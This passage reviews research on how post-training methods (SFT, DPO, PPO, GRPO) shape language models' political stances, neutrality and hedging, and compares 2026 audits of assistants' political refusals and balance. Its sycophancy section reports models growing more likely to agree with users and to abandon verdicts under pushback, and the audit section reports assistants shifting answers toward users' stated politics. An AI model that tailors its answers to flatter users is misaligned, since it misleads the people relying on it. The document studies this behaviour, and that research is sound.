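The paper's text mistakenly gives 0.46 as the change in support for immigration when opposition was preferred. The full results show that support fell by 0.06 and opposition rose by 0.46.

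Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strongly amplifies stances the SFT model already favours, but only partly shifts the model towards stances it rarely takes. Their full results show a less clear pattern. Opposition to abortion rose by 0.90, so at least 90% of the final probability was on opposition, and DPO made it the dominant stance. Averaged over all 11 topics, DPO raised support by 0.42 when support was preferred and opposition by 0.49 when opposition was preferred. Support often started higher and had less room to rise, but these figures give little reason to think that an SFT model's existing stances protect it from DPO.

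The team's explanation for the pattern is also doubtful. They write that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. But when DPO begins, the model and its reference are identical, so both scores in the DPO loss are zero for every pair, and all pairs get the same weight however probable their answers are.

PPO's apparent lack of effect calls for similar caution. When the preferred responses opposed immigration, PPO after SFT on Alpaca lowered support by 0.35 and raised opposition by 0.37. Over the 11 topics, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The paper prints the same changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, so at least one set must be wrong. If either set is correct, PPO can change stances considerably.

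The difference between the WildChat and Alpaca results fits the earlier invented example, in which the same biased reward changed an opinionated SFT model much more than a balanced one. After SFT on WildChat, the Llama model assigned at least 86% of its probability to neutral answers on abortion, so PPO would have had few supportive or opposing answers to reward. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often.

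Another weakness of the comparison between algorithms is that DPO's larger effect may come partly from the training settings. The team used the settings that earlier researchers had recommended for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times as high as that of PPO or SimPO. PPO also changed the model more when the team weakened its KL penalty.

Both answers in every artificial pair took a side, so the experiment tested only whether preference training can move a model away from neutrality. The DPO loss would work equally well to move a model toward neutrality if developers consistently preferred a balanced answer to a partisan one. Ordinary preference data didn't have that effect here, but a company that wants neutral political answers could write pairs that would.

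### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to its starting point, so its stances change less. This is the reverse of the usual convention, in which a smaller β allows the model to move further. Their own formulas and their discussion of PPO follow the usual convention, as do the formulas of Rafailov and colleagues.

With a smaller β, the model must move further from the SFT model to reach the same preference probability. Suppose training continues until the model's implied reward gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning. The preferred answer's score must then exceed the other's by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Each score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the SFT model. The difference between those logarithms must therefore reach 5.9 if β is 0.5, and 29.4 if β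 is 0.1.

The team reports that runs with different values of β confirmed their description. A smaller β could produce less change in a short run, because β also scales the corrections from the loss, and training may stop long before the model reaches the optimum. But lowering β to protect a model's neutrality would weaken the penalty meant to protect it.

### Neutrality inherited from ChatGPT

The WildChat result shows that SFT can make a model neutral, but the training answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as prone to neutral answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF. If that training made GPT-3.5 more neutral, a Llama model could become so too by imitating its answers, without preference training of its own.

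In that case, SFT on Llama would have caused the 0.38 rise in neutral answers on immigration, and RLHF on GPT-3.5 would have contributed indirectly. Measuring Llama after each stage can show when it became neutral, but not why the answers in its training data were neutral.

The experiment doesn't prove that RLHF was the original source of the neutrality either. OpenAI also trained its chat models on example answers and had its own rules for sensitive subjects, and either could have made GPT-3.5 neutral. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning with a reward model on text-davinci-003, which wrote the answers in Alpaca, yet SFT on those answers made Llama more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. So RLHF alone doesn't guarantee neutral answers for later models to learn from. But the prompts in the two datasets also differ greatly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect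 of the model that wrote the answers.

A cleaner experiment would give the same political prompts to one model before and after RLHF, then fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on each set of answers. If only the copy trained on the post-RLHF answers became neutral, the neutrality would come from RLHF even though the copy learned it through SFT. The same problem affects the finding that SFT removes much of the spread in a model's answers, since many SFT datasets consist of text from tuned models.

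### When models learn to agree with the user

A model's stance can also depend on the user's. Two studies tested models for sycophancy after each stage of training, and their findings about preference training seem to conflict. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found a case in which agreement with the user rose most during DPO. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, concluded that most sycophancy is already present before preference training.

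Parikh used 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. The model had to answer yes or no to a question like "Is Luna the better choice?", asked either alone or after the user said "I've settled on Luna." Parikh tested both options for each decision, so a model's preference for one option would cancel out. The score is the increase in yes answers, in percentage points, when the user states a choice.

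Yang and colleagues used three tests. The closest to politics was Perez and colleagues' set of user biographies with questions attached, which covers politics, philosophy and language research. The score is the share of answers that match the user's outlook, and 50% would mean no tendency to agree with the user. The table shows the results for this test and Parikh's.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
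|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, Olmo 3 7B | −1 | +13 | +18 | +18 |
| Everyday choices, Tulu 3 8B | +2 | +20 | +24 | +24 |
| Everyday choices, Olmo 3.1 32B | +19 | +19 | +42 | +36 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tulu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The results largely agree for the two models that both studies tested. SFT increased agreement with the user more than DPO did, both on everyday choices and on opinions. The apparent conflict comes from Olmo 3.1 32B, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. SFT had no effect on that model's score, while DPO more than doubled it. The larger model may respond differently to DPO, or the difference may come from its training data.

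Yang and colleagues emphasise that, across three model families and all three tests, the sycophancy scores after SFT were at least 92% of those after preference training. In some cases, this ratio understates the contribution of preference training. For example, Tulu 3's base model already scored 72.1% on opinions. Post-training added 21.4 points, of which 12.7 came from SFT and 7.2, about a third, from DPO. Most of DPO's contribution came from questions about philosophy.

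In Olmo 3 7B, the largest increase came from the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. This stage added 11.7 points, more than either SFT or DPO, even though its rewards didn't depend on anyone's preferences.

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the other tests measured whether a model avoided giving direct guidance when asked for advice, which is close to hedging. This behaviour increased sharply during SFT in all three families. The preferred answers in the preference data resembled sycophantic text more than the rejected ones did, according to a measure based on the models' activations, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

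These results have the same limitation as the WildChat experiment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. Their findings are good evidence that the preference stage of these three models added little sycophancy on average, but human preferences may still have influenced the models' sycophancy through the SFT data.

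The two studies also treat hedging differently. Yang and colleagues discarded opinion answers that reached no clear conclusion, so a model could hedge much more without changing its score. Parikh counted hedged replies as failures to agree. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the share of replies that gave a clear yes or no fell from 98% after SFT to 85% after DPO. DPO therefore seems to have made this model more agreeable but less likely to answer, or at least less likely to follow the requested format.

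Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They showed models short moral stories, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and had the user disagree. They ran this test on 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In most histories, models already yielded to users before post-training. Between the base model and the finished one, average yielding typically rose or fell by about 0.11 on a probability scale.

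For Olmo 3 7B, the extra probability of abandoning a verdict when the user disagreed rose most sharply in the later part of base training, soon after its developers added instruction data. It went from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps. A comparison that began with the finished base model would have missed this change.

Post-training did, however, mostly determine which stories a model gave way on. Huang and Cai measured how well the pattern at an earlier stage predicted the pattern in the finished model, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting from the model's answers without pressure. In the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, the score rose from 0.53 after SFT to 0.92 after DPO. In the Think version, it rose from 0.89 to only 0.91. A model saved later in training will naturally resemble the finished one more closely, but the jump in the Instruct version suggests that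 DPO can change which stories a model yields on even when the average hardly moves.

Bhatia and colleagues averaged stances over 50 questions per topic, so preference training could also have made a model neutral on some immigration questions and opinionated on others without changing the topic's average.

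## Training models on opinion mixtures chosen by the experimenter

Researchers can isolate the effect of opinions in the training data by choosing those opinions and keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues mixed the survey answers of two groups of Americans in eleven proportions and measured how closely the trained models followed each mixture. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on only one side's answers, then tested whether the models could still answer as the other side would.

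To isolate the effect of the opinions in the training data, researchers need to compare models trained on the same questions with different answers. Comparing a trained model with its untrained version isn't enough, because fine-tuning can shift political answers even when the data contain no politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they usually ended up close to each other, with no clear lean.

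### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

For each pair of groups they compared, Liu and colleagues used the Pew questions in OpinionQA on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. There were 200 such questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They trained on half of each set, with 25 rewordings of each question, and kept the other half for testing.

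The training data used each group's most common answer to represent the whole group. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported a policy, the data would show Democrats in favour and Republicans against. The data therefore exaggerated the disagreement between the groups.

The share of Democratic answers ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, with Republican answers making up the rest. In SFT, the model learned to give whichever answer the mixture assigned to an example. In DPO, every pair contained both parties' answers, and the mixture set how often the Democratic one was preferred. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question. A program then picked one party's answer at random, in the chosen proportion, and rewarded the model's answers that matched it. GRPO compares each reward with the average of the eight, so the model learns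 nothing when all eight answers are the same.

The team trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Every model first went through SFT to learn to reply with an option number. Some stopped there, while others went on to DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. Every stage before the last used an even mixture, so only the last stage's data differed.

### How far the models exaggerated the majority

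The agreement score for the two parties is

agreement = D / (D + R)

where D is the number of questions on which the model's most probable answer matches the Democrats' most common answer, and R is the same count for Republicans. When Democratic answers are in the majority, amplification is the agreement score minus their share of the training data. When they are in the minority, the subtraction is the other way round.

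Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the trained model matches the Democrats 81 times, the Republicans 9 times and neither party 10 times. Its agreement score is 81/90, or 90%, and its amplification is 20 percentage points out of a possible 30.

The table averages the published scores over the three models and the three pairs of groups. The highest possible average is 25 points. The last column shows how concentrated the models' probabilities were after training on an even mixture, from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty).

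| Training path | Amplification, questions covered in training | Amplification, new questions | Confidence after an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

Every training path exaggerated the majority opinion on the covered questions, although one of the 45 individual combinations did the opposite. The two paths that ended in DPO exaggerated it more than the two that ended in GRPO. On new questions, the models moved towards the majority opinion, but usually by less than the mixture implied.

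SFT alone scored almost as high as SFT followed by DPO, but probably for a different reason. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data, so a model that learned a 70–30 mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so this model would score 100%, even though sampling from it would produce the Republican answer 30% of the time.

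Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification fell on every path, most for SFT, but didn't disappear. This check also has a weakness, because it scores a model by its distance from the two groups' real answers, which are often close together. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, a model that reproduces its training mixture exactly by saying yes 70% of the time still gets the maximum score of 1, because its rate is above even the Democrats' 55%.

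DPO should exaggerate a majority even in the probabilities. If a share p of the pairs prefers the Democratic answer, the DPO loss is lowest when

odds after training = odds before training × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

When p is 70% and β is 0.1 (the value the team used), the odds of the Democratic answer grow by a factor of about 4,800. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would then give the Democratic answer more than 99.9% of the time.

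The same formula may explain why models trained with DPO on an even mixture became so confident. Each question had 25 rewordings, an odd number, so no question could be split evenly between the parties. A 15–10 split would raise the odds of the more common answer by a factor of 58. The model could then become nearly certain on every question while siding with each party on about half of them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that amplification was weak after SFT, DPO and GRPO because DPO made the models' answers so predictable that GRPO's eight attempts rarely differed, which gave GRPO little to learn from. The weak amplification doesn't mean that this training sequence represents a divided public better.

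For this test, the models learned from short explanations that GPT-5.4 had written in support of each assigned answer. Reasoning before answering brought their agreement scores close to the training mixture, but their confidence in the final answer stayed near the maximum. With a 70–30 mixture, the models sided firmly with the majority group on about 70% of the questions and firmly with the other group on the rest, instead of being 70% sure on each. The team always used the most probable reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much a model's answers would vary if it were asked the same question repeatedly.

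A more serious concern is that the models seem to have learned to pick certain option numbers at least as much as they learned opinions. The training data varied the wording of the questions but not the order of the answers. When the team reversed that order at test time, the effect of the mixture also reversed in most cases, so more Democratic training data made a model look more Republican. This doesn't affect the comparison of training methods much, but it makes the results a poor basis for claims about a model's values.

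### Removing a lean with balanced data

A developer who finds that a model leans to one side might train it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tried this with eleven Llama models, whose agreement with Democrats after a first round of SFT ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of SFT brought all eleven back to an even split when Democratic answers made up between 40% and 60% of the new data. DPO on balanced data changed their agreement only slightly.

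The two training objectives explain the difference. SFT trains the model to match the proportions in the data, so the best model for a balanced dataset is undecided, whatever the model's original lean. DPO multiplies the starting model's odds by a factor that depends on the data. When p is 50%, that factor is 1, so the best model is the starting model, with its lean unchanged. With β at 0.1, about 61% of the pairs would have to favour the other side to bring a 99-to-1 lean back to even. In practice, the models with extreme leans did need a clear majority of opposing answers.

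The learning rate may also have contributed, since the team set it 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO.

When training combined DPO and GRPO, often no mixture could remove a model's lean. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models never returned to even. These models had trained for two rounds on the original mixture rather than one, which may also have made their leans harder to remove.

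A model that ends up balanced can still show traces of an earlier political lean. When Llama models were told to ignore the question and give the other party's answer, the ones that were balanced after three stages of training differed by how they had started. Those that had also been balanced after the first stage switched on 38% of questions, compared with only 1% for those that had started out Republican and 4% for those that had started out Democratic. An agreement score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of how easily a user can get the model to switch answers.

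A political lean can also pass from one model to another through training data unrelated to politics. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite leans answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and the meaning of pronouns, then trained smaller student models on those answers. On the same opinion questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points on average, and the students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points in the same direction. The effect is small, but it supports the earlier concern that SFT data written by a tuned assistant can pass on some of that assistant's tendencies.

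### Answering as the other side would

Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default answer, which it gives when the prompt names no perspective, from its steerability, its ability to adopt a perspective on request. A model could favour liberal answers by default and still give a conservative's answer when asked for one. Their steerability test gives credit for a question only if the model follows the instructions for both sides. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

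For the political part of the study, the team used 719 Pew questions on which at least 65% of very liberal Democrats took one side and at least 65% of very conservative Republicans took the other. They reduced every question to two answers and used SFT to train one copy of a model on the liberal answers and another on the conservative ones. The base model, their term for the model before this training, already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions.

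The table shows averages over the two copies. The default starts at 50% because the original model sided with the liberals on 82% of questions and with the conservatives on 18%, which average to 50%.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer matches the trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |

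Recognition means correctly saying which of two answers fits a named group, again for both groups. In the last stage, the team trained the models only on recognition questions. Steerability rose to 66%, well above its starting level, while the default barely changed. The recognition questions were worded similarly to the steering instructions, so some of the gain may come from practice on a closely related task.

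Dierking and colleagues found that when steerability fell, recognition usually fell too, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. The political results don't fit this pattern. During one-sided training, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

The pattern is much clearer in the main experiment, which used everyday decisions that reflect cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. One-sided SFT lowered a Llama 3.1 model's steerability from 88% to 0.9% and its recognition from 76% to 11%. Recognition training raised both above 90%.

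Even there, multiple-choice answers overstated the loss. The models almost never picked the side they hadn't been trained on from a list, but they could still argue for it in prose. When a judge rated how well their written answers followed an instruction to take that side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral.

Released assistants don't show such a severe loss. The tuned models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' economics survey still distinguished Democrats from Republicans but exaggerated the difference.

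### When raters disagree

Real preference data contain disagreement, so Dierking and colleagues also varied how much the labels disagreed when they trained reward models on the everyday decisions. In one version, every label favoured the same side. In the others, a random 25% or 45% of the questions had the opposite label. They then trained Llama 3.1 with RLHF on each reward model. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used so far, so its values are converted here, and a small β still means a weak KL penalty.

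With the weakest penalty (β = 0.001), the model chose the majority's side by default on 92% of questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75–25, and 70% when they were split 55–45. The minority labels in the 75–25 split had no visible effect on the result.

Most of this comes from the reward models. After training on a 75–25 split, they still scored the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, including new ones, because they had learned the general pattern and treated the exceptions as noise. The gap between the majority and minority answers' scores shrank, but when the KL penalty is weak, even a small gap can lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this preference collapse and attributes it to the KL penalty, which pulls the model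 towards its starting point rather than towards the raters' actual split.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. With unanimous labels, the model chose the trained side on only 57% of questions when β was 0.1 and reached 90% when β was 0.02. These values don't transfer directly to other models, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. The weakest penalties also damaged the models, leaving about a third of their free-text answers unusable. DPO, which the team tested on GPT-4.1 mini, fixed the default almost completely at every β. Steerability stayed above 80% when β was 2 but fell below 25% when it was 0.05.

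Developers can counteract the narrowing if they decide in advance what spread of opinions they want. Dierking and colleagues added a penalty to RLHF for departing from a chosen distribution of stances on one value, while a reward model pushed the answers to one side on a different value. In both trials, the answers moved closer to the chosen distribution. One target was split evenly between individualism and loyalty to the group, with no neutral answers, and the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. A target that favoured neutral answers could presumably raise their share.

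### Hedging as one of the options

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. It can present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or reproduce the population's spread of opinion. Liu and colleagues' mixtures relate to reproducing the spread of opinion, and Dierking and colleagues' instructions test whether a model can adopt a perspective. Neither team trained models to present a range of answers, such as a two-sided reply about immigration. Their training answers always took one group's side, and their multiple-choice tests did not let the model refuse or set out both positions.

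Hedging could still spread or disappear by the same mechanism if raters agree about it more than about politics. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats, and argues, without testing it, that training on the pooled ratings would produce a direct model. With β at 0.1, the DPO formula would turn that 60% majority into about 98% direct answers, or 98% cautious ones if the majority preferred caveats.

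Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference pairs contain little political disagreement for DPO to amplify. The experiments show that preference training can turn a modest majority into a nearly fixed answer, at least in small models that choose from a list. Whether it did so in a particular assistant depends on how often the developer's raters chose between answers that disagreed, or between a balanced answer and a partisan one, and companies rarely publish those comparisons.

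## Refusals and two-sided answers in the assistants of 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers don't have access to the base models behind ChatGPT and Claude, so they can only compare the finished assistants with one another. Three tests from 2026 did this and got very different results about which assistants are neutral. OpenAI's models gave few neutral answers in two of the tests but more than any rival in the third.

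### Which questions the assistants decline to answer

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In most, the user revealed a view over seven messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", then pressed twice for a direct answer. In the rest, the user asked the question straight away.

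GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted every answer into three groups: those that take a position, those that refuse, and those that "assert a default", which means presenting one side as simply correct. A balanced answer counts as a refusal unless the assistant presents the balance as its own view, so the table combines these two-sided answers with open refusals.

| Share of answers classed as refusals | Abortion | Climate change | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
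|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0% | 1% | 58% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 16% | 0% | 27% |

The rule that assistants withhold a view on questions of value and give one on questions of fact seems to fit abortion and climate change, but not the other two topics. Whether Nazism was evil is a moral question, and the assistants almost never declined to answer it. Pineapple on pizza is purely a matter of taste, yet four of the six nearly always gave an opinion. Abortion is the only one of the four topics with a large, lasting political dispute about the answer.

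Claude declined to take a side on Catalan independence in 96% of its answers. DeepSeek usually answered the question, though it had mostly avoided the one on abortion.

The pizza question is also a better test of general hedging than the single steak sentence in Tam's experiment. If Claude's balance on abortion came from a general habit of listing options, Claude should have hedged about pizza too, but it did so in 1% of its answers. Mistral's 58% is harder to interpret because the judges often disagreed about whether a light-hearted reply about pizza expressed a view, at least when the user hadn't stated a preference. The pizza figures also cover only the first answer in each conversation, before the user began to press.

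Timoneda concludes that developers choose political restraint, weighing the downside of an unhelpful reply against the risk that someone will quote a partisan one as the company's position. The results show that the assistants can give opinions, but they are weaker evidence that anyone chose the restraint. People write more carefully about abortion than about pizza, and a model could learn that difference from its training text or its raters without a rule about abortion.

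### What a refusal rate hides

An assistant that often refuses can still be partisan when it does answer. Timoneda scored assistants' answers about abortion, excluding refusals, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). DeepSeek's answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for strongly liberal ones. GPT-5.5, which nearly always answered, also moved towards the user's position, averaging 4.8 for the first group and 8.4 for the second.

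Claude's rate was 92% overall but varied with the user's politics. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3% of its answers to everyone else. The positions it took with the strongly conservative users were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so the difference was more in how often it took a position than in how often it agreed with the user.

Assistants also expressed opinions before users asked for them. Gemma refused all 900 times it was asked for its opinion on abortion, at first by summarizing both sides at length and then, when pressed, by explaining that the question has no objective answer. But its earlier replies to strongly liberal users had leaned toward their views, reaching an average of 7.0 after the third statement of those views. An audit that recorded only the answers to direct questions would have missed this.

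A model that never refuses a question may still not answer it firmly. Grok always answered the question about climate change, but its average score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 when the user had revealed nothing to 6.8 with strongly sceptical users. Gemma stayed closer to the consensus when it answered, but it avoided the question nearly half the time with climate sceptics.

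The classification seems reliable, since the two judges gave the same label to 94% of answers. It is less certain that a "refusal" is neutral. Before the main study, Timoneda had hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model. The judges later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had scored 208 of those (37%) slightly on the legal-abortion side of the midpoint, which suggests that a two-sided answer can lean one way without stating a view.

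### Thirty words or a whole essay

In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six assistants political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), both sides in 17%.

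These percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, so a single answer would move a score by about three points. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 is much too large to come from one or two answers, but the smaller differences between assistants mean little.

The choice of questions matters more. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Few people would call it left-wing bias to give only the case against conquest. The Decoder also points out that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. A one-sided answer on those topics resembles the firm answers on climate change in Timoneda's audit, and an assistant that always presents two sides would score higher for balance by being less accurate.

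A balanced answer can fit in thirty words. This invented example on the death penalty has 29: "Supporters of the death penalty say it delivers justice and deters murder. Opponents say it risks executing innocent people, costs more than prison and falls hardest on the poor." It would presumably count as giving both sides, although it has two arguments for and three against. But an assistant that must be brief may keep only the argument it would have put first. Without the word limit, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 give far fewer one-sided answers to the Post's questions.

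A Swedish study from the same summer used much longer texts. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, combined 107 policy proposals from the Swedish election campaign with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt and gave them all to six models, making 148,302 requests in total. Answers could run to about 1,000 tokens. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer as supporting the proposal, opposing it, neutral or a refusal.

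With the neutral prompts, GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, far more than any other model's. The next table shows this result alongside those from the other two tests. A dash means that the test didn't include the company's model or that the reports give no figure.

| | Timoneda: no view of its own on abortion | Washington Post: both sides in 30 words | Bruinsma and colleagues: proposals with mostly neutral texts |
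|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | 7% | 17% | 72% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 92% | 57% | 29% |
| Google (Gemma in the first column, Gemini in the others) | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| xAI (Grok) | 85% | – | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | – | 10% |
| Mistral | 78% | – | 21% |

GPT moves from the bottom of the first column to the top of the last, while Claude and Grok move down. Some of this may be because the tests used different model versions. The Swedish study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an OpenAI model labelled only "GPT Chat Latest", which may not be GPT-5.5. But all three tests included Grok 4.3. It usually declined to take a side when a user asked about abortion, yet it wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 of the 107 Swedish proposals.

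The writing tasks explain much of that. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example, the "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argues only for the euro has done what the user asked, so its text is weak evidence of its politics. No model produced mostly opposing texts on any proposal, which fits this reading. GPT's balanced texts might even be a failure to follow the instruction. The other two tests use direct questions about what the assistant thinks, so a one-sided answer there is stronger evidence of its politics.

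Length alone doesn't produce balance either. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its short answers for the Post. When it could write much longer answers, it was still mostly neutral on only 11 of the Swedish proposals.

Open refusals were rare in the Swedish texts, at 0.9% overall and 0.2% for GPT. GPT was neutral by default, but mostly took a side when the prompt did. It argued for a proposal 83% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it 98% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea.

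Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking the classifier against human coders. Their neutral category also includes descriptive or unclear texts, so the 72% is an upper limit on the share of proposals for which GPT set out two sides on most tasks. The length limit could also have affected the results, because the analysis kept texts that were cut off, and an essay that left its objections until last would lose them.

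### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want balance without refusals. In a post about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers on politically sensitive subjects "without promoting any particular agenda". In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to represent several perspectives where there is no consensus, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks.

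OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults. Three of them bear directly on hedging:

- personal political expression, where the model presents a political opinion as its own
- asymmetric coverage, where it favours one side although the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer
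- political refusals, where it declines to engage without a valid reason

The other two faults are dismissing the user's viewpoint and amplifying it. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that personal opinions were among the most common faults. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. One of the GPT-5 models also graded the answers.

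OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses were political (a hypothetical figure), 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI's ideal answer on abortion would set out the main positions and endorse none. Timoneda's judges would class that answer as a refusal, so a model that fully met OpenAI's standard would have a refusal rate close to 100% in the audit. GPT-5.5's rate was 7%. It often gave views of its own, which is a fault under OpenAI's test. Users in the audit pressed for a direct answer, a milder form of the forced-choice problem, but GPT-5.5 took a position almost every time even with users who had revealed nothing about themselves. OpenAI's published results are for GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 may also behave differently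 from that model.

Anthropic's figures also reflect a different definition of refusal. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's healthcare policy. It reported refusal rates of 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Timoneda's audit reported 92% for Opus 4.8 on abortion. Anthropic counts a refusal only when the model declines to help, so a two-sided answer counts as compliance. Most of its prompts also ask for writing or analysis, which a model can supply without giving its own opinion.

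| | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, compares the two answers in a pair, so a high score doesn't show that a model hedges. Two equally strong one-sided essays would score high, and so would two equally cautious ones. Grok 4 and Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about equally often, but Grok was far more even-handed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%.

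Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers, including its own. Its judgements of even-handedness matched GPT-5's 92% of the time, so Anthropic's choice of grader probably didn't determine the result. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (the standing instructions a developer adds before a conversation), but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic says such prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, so this difference may have affected the comparison.

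In Timoneda's audit, users asked identical questions after revealing different political views, and Claude answered some conservatives and almost nobody else. Neither company's test would easily detect this, because Anthropic's uses a single request at a time and OpenAI's varies the slant of the question.

### What differences between companies can show

Anthropic says that since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that match a written list of character traits. One trait is to discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". The reward is based on what Anthropic wrote, regardless of what its raters would have preferred.

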